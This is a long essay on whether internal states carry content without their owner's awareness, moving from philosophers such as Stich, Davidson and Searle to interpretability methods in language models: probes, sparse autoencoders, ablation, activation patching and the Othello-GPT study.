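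Stich gives two reasons for denying that these states are beliefs. People can normally report what they believe, or at least become aware of it, but they have no such access to the difference between their retinal images. Beliefs also combine freely with one another. Suppose you believe that if English has a certain grammatical rule, then Chomsky is badly mistaken. If you come to believe that English has the rule, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is only stored in the part of your mind that processes speech, you won't draw that conclusion, even though you use the rule every time you speak.

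The pupil example shows why Stich needs both reasons. If someone had asked Hess's subjects about the pupils, some might have noticed the difference, so the information was not wholly inaccessible to them. Stich suggests that the question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas asking someone her mother's maiden name brings up a belief she already has. Before being asked, a man who thought that the girl's earlobes were also larger would not have concluded that several of her features were larger.

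Gilbert Harman held that we infer how far away things are from cues such as overlap and texture, and that this chain of inference begins with the stimulation of the retina. Since he also held that we infer only from beliefs, he concluded that even retinal stimulations are beliefs. Stich agrees that inference may begin that early but denies that only beliefs take part in it. Stich's view seems better, because these states would still differ from ordinary beliefs in access and integration even if we called them beliefs. Both allow that the states carry content their owner never reports.

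### Davidson on belief and the concept of belief

Donald Davidson would deny that Wynn's infants believed there were two toys. Roskies reconstructs his main argument as follows:

1. Anything that has propositional attitudes (beliefs, desires, hopes and so on) has some beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So anything that has propositional attitudes has language.

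The regress does not refute the second premise, although that premise resembles the view that content needs a second-order attitude. Davidson requires a general grasp of what belief is and some beliefs about beliefs, but not a separate attitude about each state. One general ability can cover every belief a person has, including her beliefs about beliefs. So he can reject premise 1 of the regress and still hold that belief requires second-order thought.

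Davidson's reason is that a believer must understand that she could be wrong. Murphy, in *Donald Davidson*, illustrates this with the hammer orchid, whose lip looks like a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it. A man who made such an error could later realise that he had taken a plant for a woman. The wasp never distinguishes between how things seemed and how they were, so perhaps we should say that it has no belief to be mistaken about. Davidson adds that we learn this distinction only by communicating with others who respond to the same things. He takes surprise as a sign that a creature grasps the distinction, since someone who is surprised discovers that the world is not as she believed.

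Roskies replies that no single notion of "the concept of belief" makes all the premises true. On a demanding notion, having the concept means being able to attribute false beliefs to other people. Many psychologists think that children can't do this until they are about four. If they are right, the second premise is false, because two-year-olds can tell us what they want and think. Other studies suggest that infants can attribute false beliefs before they can speak, which would make the third premise false. On a weaker notion, having the concept only means grasping that appearances can differ from reality. If surprise is the test of this, infants pass it before they have language, so the third premise is again false.

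Davidson could answer that an infant who stares when a toy is missing is surprised about the toy, not about the falsity of her own belief. That is a fair point about surprise. But if surprise in his sense requires the thought that one's belief was false, we need a new reason to think that every believer must be capable of it, and the wasp example does not provide one. A dog that digs where it buried a bone, finds nothing and searches elsewhere seems to revise its view of where the bone is, whether or not it thinks about its views.

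Davidson's conclusion is about belief and other propositional attitudes. He does not deny that animals have cognitive abilities, and his argument does not rule out that a state in the visual system can represent depth. The argument therefore bears on the constitution claim only for beliefs.

### Searle's connection principle

John Searle's view threatens Stich's examples more directly. His connection principle says that every state with content of its own must be one that could, at least in principle, become conscious. He accepts ordinary unconscious beliefs, such as a sleeping woman's belief that Paris is in France. But he denies content to rules of grammar and stages of visual processing that could never become conscious. On his view these are just processes in the brain. Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, fills in the steps of the argument,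 which are roughly these:

1. Every state with content has an "aspectual shape", meaning that it presents its object in one way rather than another. A thirsty man may want water without wanting H₂O, if he has never heard of H₂O.
2. Facts about behaviour and neurons do not by themselves constitute an aspectual shape.
3. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing is there except neurons and their activity.
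4. Yet unconscious mental states do have aspectual shapes.
5. So they must have them through a relation to something else, and the only suitable relation is that of being a possible conscious thought.

Searle can reject premise 1 of the regress, because being able to become conscious is not the same as being the object of an attitude. But he also denies that the states in Stich's examples have content.

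Ludwig accepts the connection principle but thinks this argument fails. Premise 2 might mean that no description of neurons logically entails an aspectual shape. But the neurons could still *cause* the state to have one, and then there is no need to look for a relation to consciousness. Or premise 2 might mean that neurons are not enough even to cause an aspectual shape. But then they would not be enough in conscious states either, and Searle insists that they are. He could say that only the neurons involved in unconscious states are insufficient, but his opponents deny this, and he has given no independent reason to believe it.

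In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore complain that Searle never explains why content should require possible consciousness. They say he relies on it only because he can think of nothing else to distinguish real content from as-if content, and they ask why the difference should not depend on the humidity or the time of day instead. They also doubt that anyone can state the principle properly. To exclude any of the states that cognitive scientists posit, it must require that each unconscious state with content could itself have been conscious. Yet becoming conscious changes what a state does, and what a state does helps to determine what kind of state it is. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, for example, you can often guess its first letter and number of syllables. The state behind these guesses may behave so differently from consciously remembering the word that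 it could not have been the same state, in which case it would have content that could not have been conscious.

Neither objection refutes Searle's intuition, as Ludwig admits, but an intuition is not enough to overturn researchers' explanations of depth perception. *Searle and the "Deep Unconscious"* (1996) goes further and offers Ruth Millikan's theory, which bases content on biological function, as an alternative to basing it on consciousness.

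### Content and conscious experience

Other philosophers, including Horgan and Tienson, hold that content comes from conscious experience but do not rely on Searle's argument. Suppose a brain in a vat has experiences exactly like yours, including one of seeming to see a red cup. The brain has never encountered a cup, but its impression that a red cup is there can still be true or false. Since you and the brain have the same experience in entirely different surroundings, the experience itself appears to supply the content.

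Someone who thinks that content always depends on surroundings will deny that the brain's experience is about cups. Even if the argument works, it shows only that experience is enough for some content. To threaten the claim that Stich's states have content, it would have to show that nothing else is enough. Defenders often reply that unconscious states have content only in a secondary sense, because of their links to conscious ones. This reply also needs an argument, since the state that measures the difference between the two eyes' images can be wrong about that difference whether or not anything conscious follows.

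Some philosophers who give consciousness a central role do so only in their account of belief. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later essay with the same title as Stich's, distinguishes beliefs by their dispositions to affect conscious experience and says that subdoxastic states are disposed to take part in unconscious representational processes. It describes a hypothetical person who is disposed to judge consciously that a grammatical principle holds, but who never combines this with her other beliefs to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Her state has one of Stich's two marks of belief, access to consciousness, but lacks the other, inferential integration with her other beliefs. It represents the principle whichever mark is used to define belief.

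Even the strongest of these views does not make content depend on second-order attitudes. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) distinguishes consciousness from self-consciousness, and notes that mice may well be conscious without being very self-conscious. On a view that grounds content in experience, a language model's states have content only if the model is conscious, but whether it says it is conscious makes no difference. Chalmers recounts that the Google engineer Blake Lemoine asked the language model LaMDA 2 whether it wanted people to know it was sentient, and it said yes. When Reed Berkowitz asked GPT-3 the same question with "not sentient" in place of "sentient", one of its answers was "Yes, I'm not sentient".

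### Higher-order theories of consciousness

David Rosenthal holds that a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about being in it. As Kriegel formulates this kind of theory, if a state M is conscious, then another state M* is directed at M. This is a theory of consciousness, but someone who accepted it and also believed that all content is conscious would have to conclude that all content requires a higher-order thought.

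But the two views are incompatible. M* must have content, because it is a thought about M. If all content were conscious, M* would be conscious and would need a further thought M** about it, and so on, which is the original regress. Rosenthal avoids this by holding that M* is usually not conscious. His theory therefore needs at least one state that has content without any thought about it.

M also normally has its content before the higher-order thought occurs. If I have an unconscious thought that the kettle is on and then become aware of it, the higher-order thought represents me as thinking that the kettle is on. It would be inaccurate if I had not already been thinking that. Rosenthal allows that a higher-order thought can be wrong about M, or can occur when there is no M, so a conscious state does not always have an underlying first-order state. But the possibility of error is further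 evidence that the higher-order thought does not create M's content, because it could not be wrong about content it created.

### Original and derived content

A different worry is that content comes from whoever interprets the system. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because people use it that way. Philosophers call such content *derived*, and they call content *original* if it does not come from anyone else's use or interpretation. The engineer who labeled a direction at layer six "question" might likewise have given it content. This worry is about the engineer's attitudes, and it would arise even if the model had no attitudes or reports.

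Daniel Dennett doubts that anything has original content. In a 1987 essay, he describes a drinks machine that enters a particular state when it accepts an American quarter. Its owner moves it to Panama, where people use it with quarter-balboas, coins that it can't tell from quarters. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the same state now means that a quarter-balboa has gone in, and an American quarter produces it by mistake. Dennett thinks that people are in the same position, except that natural selection takes the place of the owner. Searle would answer that the machine has only as-if content and that a conscious thought is different. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, calls Searle's view of consciousness highly idiosyncratic. One can side with Dennett about consciousness without accepting that human content is derived, because natural selection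 does not interpret anything and the functions it produces do not depend on what anybody thinks.

Dennett also holds that a creature has beliefs if attributing them is a good way to predict what it will do. Morgan and Piccinini give the example of a mosquito that bites someone. We could say it wants to annoy the person, but it is more charitable to say it wants food. Where two interpretations are equally good, there is no further fact about which is right. The creature only has to behave in such a way that the interpretation would work. Nobody has to carry it out, so the account does not restart the regress in which an interpreter's attitudes need another interpreter.

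On the interpretivist view, a system's reports are part of the behaviour that an interpretation must make sense of, but they have no special authority. When the engineer's model outputs "No", a good interpretation has to explain that answer, and it might do so by saying that the model is repeating what people write about language models. Interpretivism is therefore compatible with the claim that a system's states can have content even if the system doesn't take them to. It is a bigger problem for the evidence claim, because if "this is a question" and "this opens with a question word" predicted the model's behaviour equally well in every case, there would be no fact about which was the content, and so nothing for any method to discover.

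Interpretation also has a part in Stich's account of representation. He suggests that a state represents that something is so by *resembling* the belief that it is so, in its causes, its effects or the inferences it takes part in. How much resemblance we require depends on our purposes rather than on a fixed minimum. So whether the state that measures the difference between the eyes' images counts as representing it depends partly on us. How much that state resembles a belief does not depend on us, just as the height of a hill does not depend on how high we require a mountain to be.

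## What probes and learned features show about carrying information

If a state's content doesn't depend on the system's attitudes towards it, researchers should be able to look for it without asking the system anything. Harding explains in detail how to do this for language models. Suppose BERT, a language model tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, she needs to know what it would take for part of BERT to represent a word as a verb.

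Harding divides the network at a chosen layer into an upstream part, which turns the input into an activation, and a downstream part, which turns the activation into the output. In the engineer's twelve-layer model, layers one to six are upstream and the rest are downstream. The information condition concerns how the activation varies with the input, so it depends only on the upstream part. The use condition requires the downstream part to use that information to perform the task. Misrepresentation also involves the downstream part, which might respond to the activation for "waltzes" as it normally responds to verbs. Harding describes the three conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt the same three conditions in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

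Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels in how the word "representation" is used. At the first, which is the broad usage, carrying information is enough. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that some later process could use. At the third, the system must actually use it. For example, when a person judges which way a field of moving dots is drifting, many parts of her nervous system carry usable information about the direction of particular dots, but perhaps only some of them affect her judgement, and only those would count at the third level. Baker and colleagues don't regard the third level as more correct than the others, since researchers with different aims need different notions. Harding's conditions don't include the second level separately, but it is important for interpreting the methods below, which mostly measure whether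 information is present and easy to read.

### From a probe's score to bits

An activation carries information about a property if the two are statistically dependent, so that knowing the activation changes how likely the property is. This dependence is defined over many inputs taken together. For example, an engineer can treat a value of 3 on one sentence as evidence that the sentence is a question only because values near 3 usually go with questions. For this reason, Harding treats the whole pattern of activations, one for each input, as the primary carrier of information.

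Researchers usually test for dependence with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activation. Write *h* for the layer-six activation. A linear probe for questions computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The result *p* is the probability that the sentence is a question. To train the probe, the engineer runs 800 of her thousand sentences through the model and stores the activations. She then adjusts *w* and *b* until the probe gives high probabilities to the right answers. The model's own weights stay as they were. She tests the probe on the other 200 sentences, because it might have done well on the first 800 just by memorising them.

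Suppose that the test set has 100 questions and 100 other sentences, and that the probe gets 90 of each right. Let *Z* be the sentence type. The information that the activation carries about *Z* is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty, measured in bits:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Since half the sentences are questions, H(Z) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Whichever answer the probe gives, it has a 10% chance of being wrong. Someone who knows only the probe's answer is therefore left with an uncertainty of

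H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the answer supplies 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The probe works out its answer from the activation alone, so the answer can't contain more information about the sentence type than the activation does. The activation therefore carries *at least* 0.53 bits, and a better probe might find more.

Information doesn't rise in proportion to accuracy. With the same balanced set and symmetric errors, 75% accuracy gives 0.19 bits and 99% gives 0.92. The engineer should also allow for her small test set. The probe got 180 of 200 answers right, so its accuracy on new sentences could easily be anywhere from 86% to 94%, which puts the lower bound between about 0.42 and 0.67 bits.

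None of this shows that the network uses those bits. Suppose someone rewrote layers seven to twelve to ignore whatever the probe detects. The activations at layer six would be the same, and the probe would still be right 90% of the time. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a similar result in real models. Ravichander and colleagues built training sets in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so knowing the property could not help a model with its task. Probes could sometimes predict the property from the trained models' activations anyway. To find out whether a network uses information, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens downstream.

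The probe's twenty mistakes are not examples of misrepresentation either. If the probe classifies "What a day it was" as a question, the later layers may make the same error, or they may decode the activation correctly where the probe fails.

### Memorisation and conditional probing

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, such as the accuracy of a probe trained on the same network with random weights. Belinkov reports that several groups tried this comparison and found that probes could recover a good deal of information even from random networks' activations. This is possible because the activations are still computed from the sentence, and arbitrary arithmetic can scramble sentences without erasing the differences between them.

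Another worry is that a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network's activations. For example, a powerful probe trained to predict parts of speech could use the activation only to identify the word, then give the part of speech it memorised for that word during training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed *control tasks* to detect this. As Belinkov explains, they replaced the real labels with random ones that a probe could learn only by memorising. In the control version of the part-of-speech task, a word such as "dog" might get an arbitrary tag and keep it wherever it occurs. They called the difference between a probe's scores on the real task and the control task its *selectivity*. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on arbitrary tags, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and the 97% would reflect the probe's ability to memorise more than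 what the network encodes.

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes tended to have high selectivity and more complex probes low selectivity. Harding explains that this matters for representation because researchers don't know how the downstream part of a network uses an activation, so they use probes as stand-ins for it. It is implausible that the downstream part works by memorising a label for each word, so a probe that does this is a poor stand-in. Harding adds that researchers also use probes to locate the layers where information is easiest to extract and where more resource-intensive experiments are worth running. A simple linear probe may be suitable for this even if the network extracts the information in a more complicated way.

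Control tasks don't measure what an activation adds to the information in the word itself. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an activation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this activation would do worse than a probe given only the word. The usual comparison would suggest that the activation adds nothing, even though it contains the information the network extracted from context.

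Conditional probing gives the probe both the activation and a baseline B, here a list of numbers that identifies the word regardless of its context. It trains one probe on B joined to the activation and a second on B joined to a row of zeros, then subtracts the second score from the first. The difference measures what the activation adds to B. In the language model RoBERTa, the older comparison with B suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that what fades is mostly information available from the word alone, and that the network keeps the part worked out from context much deeper. In an earlier model, ELMo, the measured drop from the first contextual layer to the second was 0.04 bits with the older comparison and 0.02 with conditional probing.

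The engineer could use the same method, with B recording whether the sentence ends in a question mark. If the activation adds almost no information beyond B, most of her 0.53 bits could have come from the punctuation.

### Which information is usable

A network computes its activations from the sentence, so no activation can carry more information about the sentence type, measured as I(Z; h), than the sentence itself. By this measure, twelve layers of processing can lose information but cannot add any. Hewitt and colleagues point out that giving every sentence its own serial number would preserve all of the information, but in a form almost no one could use.

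They therefore measure *usable* information, a notion from Xu and colleagues. The researcher chooses a family of probes, such as all linear ones, and defines uncertainty as what remains after the best probe in that family has made its predictions. On this measure, processing can add information, because it can make a property readable by a linear probe when no linear probe could read it before. The choice of family amounts to a hypothesis about how the network stores the property.

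Researchers most often choose linear probes. These suit transformers because the attention and feed-forward blocks begin by multiplying the residual stream by matrices, so if a property lies along one direction, a later block can pick it up in a single step. Similarly, according to Baker and colleagues, neuroscientists often call information "explicit" when one plausible further stage of processing in the brain could extract it, and they use linear readability as a test.

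The retina shows both the appeal and the weakness of this test. The signals that leave the eye contain information about which objects are in view. This information matters for nearly everything an animal does, but it is too tangled for a linear probe to extract. Later visual areas reorganise the signals until a linear probe can extract it. It seems right to say that the later areas represent the objects and the retina doesn't. Yet a complicated enough decoder could identify objects from retinal signals, and the rest of a sighted person's visual system is such a decoder. So one could say that a person's retina represents objects for that person, although not for an outsider with a simple decoder.

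Whether information is in a usable format depends on who or what is trying to use it. An encrypted document, for example, is readable only to someone with the key. In a network, the information has to be usable by the downstream part, and a linear probe is only a guess about what that part can do.

The guess can be wrong in either direction. Six further layers, each with nonlinear steps, can extract things that a linear probe can't, so a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is unavailable to the network. A successful probe is better evidence that the network could use the information, but its task may not require it. Baker and colleagues cite work on an image classifier trained only to name objects, a task that calls for ignoring their poses. A linear decoder could still recover the poses from the classifier's middle layers, though not from the input or the output layer.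 The network may have needed to compute the pose in order to discount it, or the pose may have been a by-product, and we can't determine which from the probe.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only properties that somebody thought to look for, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* learns from the activations without any labels. Researchers train this small additional network to rebuild each activation from a few parts, selected from a very large stock. Their hope that these parts will be meaningful rests on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time.

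Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained many autoencoders on the middle layer of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B. An activation *x* there is a list of 2,304 numbers, and each autoencoder had 73,728 features to build it from. The basic design has two steps:

1. The *encoder* computes a value for every feature, z = f(W_enc x + b_enc). The function f sets many of these values to zero, for example by replacing every negative number with zero.
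2. The *decoder* computes a reconstruction, x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction is a sum of the active features' directions plus a constant.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible on average, over several hundred million tokens of text:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the values of all active features, multiplied by a constant λ. Activating a feature therefore lowers the loss only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. Many recent designs drop the second term and instead limit how many features can be active.

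The result is tens of thousands of unlabeled directions. To label one, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to fifteen of the passages that activated it most strongly and had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, briefly describe what they had in common, such as "math expressions". To score the label, they took 50 passages that activated the direction at various strengths and 50 random passages that didn't. A separate run of GPT-4o-mini used only the description to predict which passages activated the direction. The score is the proportion of correct predictions, so guessing would give 0.5.

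GPT-4o-mini's labels are important here, but they aren't self-reports by Gemma, the model under study. GPT-4o-mini describes passages of text, as a human annotator might, and nobody asks Gemma about its states. Even if Gemma wrote the labels, it would be describing the passages it was shown rather than its own activations.

Labels based on the strongest examples can be too narrow. If the fifteen sentences with the highest values on the engineer's feature were all polite requests, the label might be "polite requests", even though the feature is also active on rude questions. Including weaker activations in the test catches some of these mistakes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, mostly used a finer test called *fuzzing*, in which a language model sees passages with certain tokens marked and uses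 the label to judge whether the marks are correct. An older method, which requires more computation, has the language model predict the feature's value at every token. All of these tests measure only how well the label predicts when the feature is active, so even a perfect score would not show whether later layers use the feature.

### Labels in random networks

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version they randomised all the weights, and in another they kept the trained input vector for each token. They also ran a control in which a token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

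For each autoencoder, the researchers sampled 100 features, had a large language model label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where the random networks did worse. Bricken and colleagues had also found earlier that label scores differed between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one.

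A rare word such as "serendipitous" enters a random network as the same vector each time. The network's random matrices transform that vector, but the result usually still differs from the vectors for other words. An autoencoder can find a direction that is active for "serendipitous" and little else, and a labeler can then describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve a sparse structure already present in language, or may even add to it. They found some support for each explanation in toy models but did not settle which matters more.

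The features of the trained and random networks differed in kind, though. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. In random networks, most features were tied to one token or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those features responded to something more abstract than particular words. An average label score does not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues note that their result does not show that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models.

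In the random networks, a feature labeled "the word serendipitous" does carry information about that word, so the label is accurate in that sense. But a random network performs no task, so its features can't satisfy Harding's use condition. The experiment is best seen as showing that a feature can have an accurate label without representing anything to the network.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random, and in another the encoder weights that determine when each feature is active. In a third, which they call "soft-frozen", each direction could move during training but had to stay fairly close to its random starting point. The soft-frozen version had a label score of about 0.87, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. When they used each autoencoder's best single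 feature to predict properties such as a text's topic or language, the partly random versions scored about 0.69 and the ordinary ones 0.72. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any property by luck.

The soft-frozen result is less damaging than it first appears, because the autoencoder could still have learned a good deal. The limit on movement let each direction turn by about 37 degrees, which is a lot in a space where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder completely, only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7. This suggests that training matters for labels, but that a high average score is poor evidence of how much an autoencoder has learned.

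In their other experiment, they made artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, about 20 at a time, and gave autoencoders the correct number of features to find. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all common ones. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, which real ones don't, but Korznikov and colleagues expect a more realistic test to be harder. So if an autoencoder's list has no "question" feature, that is weak evidence that the network has no information about questions.

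### Comparing learned features with plain probes

If autoencoders isolate the properties a network encodes, a classifier given just a few of their features should do well. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, including sentiment, factual recall and the detection of toxic text. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes the method as ranking features by how much their average value differs between the "yes" and "no" examples, keeping the top few, and training a simple classifier on those.

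The outcome depended partly on which probes the autoencoder features were compared with. Some versions of the autoencoder method used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas a standard probe uses only the activation at the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that the autoencoders' apparent advantage shrank once plain probes could also use the whole text. But it warns against attributing all the disagreements between studies to this difference, since the studies also vary in their models, classifiers and ways of choosing features.

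*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applied both methods to a network trained on neutrino data and got very different results. A linear probe could predict the angular reconstruction error (how far off an estimated direction was) with a score of 0.925, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No single autoencoder feature passed the validation tests for the same property. The paper notes that the comparison somewhat favors the probe, which had labels to learn from and could combine all 256 numbers in the activation. The autoencoder learned its features without labels, and each feature was tested alone.

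A plain probe is usually the better tool for someone who already knows which property she wants to test for. An autoencoder is more useful when she doesn't, because its features may suggest properties she hadn't thought of. She can then train a probe to check them.

### What the researcher contributes

Neither method relies on the model's reports. The engineer can train her probe, or fit an autoencoder and label its features, without asking the model whether it keeps track of questions. When she does ask, the model answers "No", but that answer doesn't change the 0.53 bits. This supports the evidence claim, at least as far as information is concerned.

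But both methods depend on the researcher's choices. Someone using a probe chooses the property, the probe family and the examples. The amount of information also depends on the examples. If only 5% of the engineer's sentences had been questions, H(Z) would have been 0.29 bits, and no activation could have carried more than that about the sentence type. Someone using an autoencoder chooses the number of features, how many can be active at once and the training texts. A labeler then describes each feature in words, and will naturally use concepts that people already have.

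Once the engineer has chosen a set of sentences, the dependence between sentence type and activation exists whether or not she tests for it, just as the link between smoking and lung cancer existed before anyone studied it. She chooses which of the many dependences to measure. Baker and colleagues describe a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture, and at the first of Baker and colleagues' three levels it represents all of these at once. Similarly, a probe for question marks would probably have done about as well on the engineer's activations as her probe for questions.

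## What interventions show about whether a state is used

The engineer's probe can tell her that an activation carries information about questions, but not whether later layers use that information. A very small network shows how far apart the two can be. Each input to this network has a property z, which is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest. The network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y:

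h₁ = z

h₂ = z

y = 1·h₁ + 0·h₂

A probe can read z from either unit without error, so each unit carries one full bit about z. But only h₁ affects the output. If the engineer fixes h₁ at 0, y is 0 for every input and is wrong half the time. If she fixes h₂ at 0, y still equals z on every input. She could not have learned this by probing the hidden units, because the two units have the same value on every input. They differ only in their output weights, which are 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂, and a probe on the hidden units does not measure those weights.

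In a small enough network, a researcher can tell whether a state is used by reading the weights. In a language model, the path from an activation to the output runs through billions of weights and many nonlinear steps, so researchers have to intervene instead.

A network can use a unit even when intervening on that unit leaves the output unchanged. Suppose h₁ and h₂ both carry z, and y is the larger of the two. Fixing either unit at 0 makes no difference, because the other still carries z, but fixing both at 0 makes y 0 whatever z is. Harding warns that back-up mechanisms in real models can similarly hide the effect of an intervention.

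### Ablation

Removing a unit or a direction in this way is called *ablation*. The simplest version sets the value to 0, but this can introduce wrong information as well as remove the original information. In the small network, h₁ is 0 when z is 0, so setting h₁ to 0 on an input where z is 1 gives the output step the value for the wrong z. A value of 0.5 would favour neither answer. The engineer had the same problem when she forced her feature to 0 on a question, because the feature is usually 0 on sentences that are not questions.

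Harding's version of ablation removes only information that the downstream part could plausibly decode. It has to meet two conditions:

1. Every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the downstream part becomes less certain about the property.
2. Probes for other properties give roughly the same answers as before.

The network uses the information on a given input if such an edit makes its output worse at the task.

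The second condition guards against attributing an effect to one property when changing another property caused it. Suppose BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher removes the information about whether each noun is singular or plural, and BERT then gives the two verbs equal probability. BERT may have been using that information, but if the edit also scrambled the information about which words depend on which, BERT may just have become unable to identify which noun was the subject. Nobody can check every other property, so Harding suggests checking those that could explain the result, keeping the edit small, and comparing it with random edits of the same size.

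One existing method comes fairly close to this. Researchers train a linear probe, delete the part of the activation that it reads, train another probe on what is left, and continue until no linear probe succeeds. If the probe reads a single direction *w* of length 1, the deletion is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

Deleting directions is an imperfect way to remove a property, because a nonlinear probe can sometimes still recover the property afterwards, and the deleted directions may overlap with those that carry other properties.

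Harding also uses edits to test for misrepresentation. To check whether BERT misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb in the earlier example, a researcher can shift the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, this is evidence that the original activation misrepresented the word.

### Patching, steering and interchange interventions

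In *activation patching*, researchers copy an activation from one run of the network into another. For example, a model normally continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Researchers record an activation from the plural sentence and insert it in the same place while the model processes the singular one. If "are" becomes more likely, something in the copied activation affects the number of the verb. The network really does produce the copied activation, but it may not fit with the rest of the new run. Harding points out that the method works best when two inputs differ in only one property, which is hard to arrange outside simple cases. The method also assumes that the network correctly represented the sentence the activation came from.

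*Steering* adds a vector to the activation instead:

x′ = x + αv

Here *v* is a direction, often one that a probe has learned, and α sets how far to move the activation along it. Researchers can use the same vector on any input. In concept-injection experiments, they add the vector and then ask the model whether it notices anything.

Patching and steering show that an activation affects the output. An *interchange intervention* checks whether it does so in the way that a particular algorithm predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. In their version, the input is two shapes and two faces, and the question is whether the relation between the shapes, same or different, is also the relation between the faces. A simple algorithm has two intermediate steps:

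B₁ = 1 if the shapes are the same, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if the faces have the same expression, otherwise 0

C = 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0 ("no")

When the input is two circles, a smile and a frown, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, so the algorithm answers "no". Replacing B₁ with its value for another input, in which the shapes are a circle and a square, changes it to 0. B₁ then matches B₂, so the algorithm answers "yes". A researcher who thinks that some part of a network plays the same role as B₁ can make the same swap there and check whether the network also outputs "yes". She repeats this for many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*. If every swap gives the predicted output, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

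B₁ can correspond to several units together. In a network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand, one unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to 0. The two units are equal only when the shapes are the same, so B₁ corresponds to the pair. In networks that learned the task from examples, Geiger and others could not find any group of units for which swaps gave the outputs that the algorithm predicts. They succeeded after rotating the hidden layer's axes so that each new axis mixed several units. Their method, *distributed alignment search*, adjusts the rotation until the swaps give the predicted outputs.

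### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known use of these methods on a learned "internal model". The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Four discs start on the central tiles, which leaves 60 tiles to play on.

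The network had 60 tokens, one for each of these tiles, and each game was a list of moves such as F5, D6, C3. It started with random weights and learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal play. Its input did not give the rules, the colours or the shape of the board, not even that C4 is next to B4. But *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) emphasises that whether a move is legal depends on discs all over the board. Every move changes some of those discs.

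The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time on games it had not seen, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% for probes trained on a network with random weights. A probe with one nonlinear step had an error rate of 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with about 26% for the random network.

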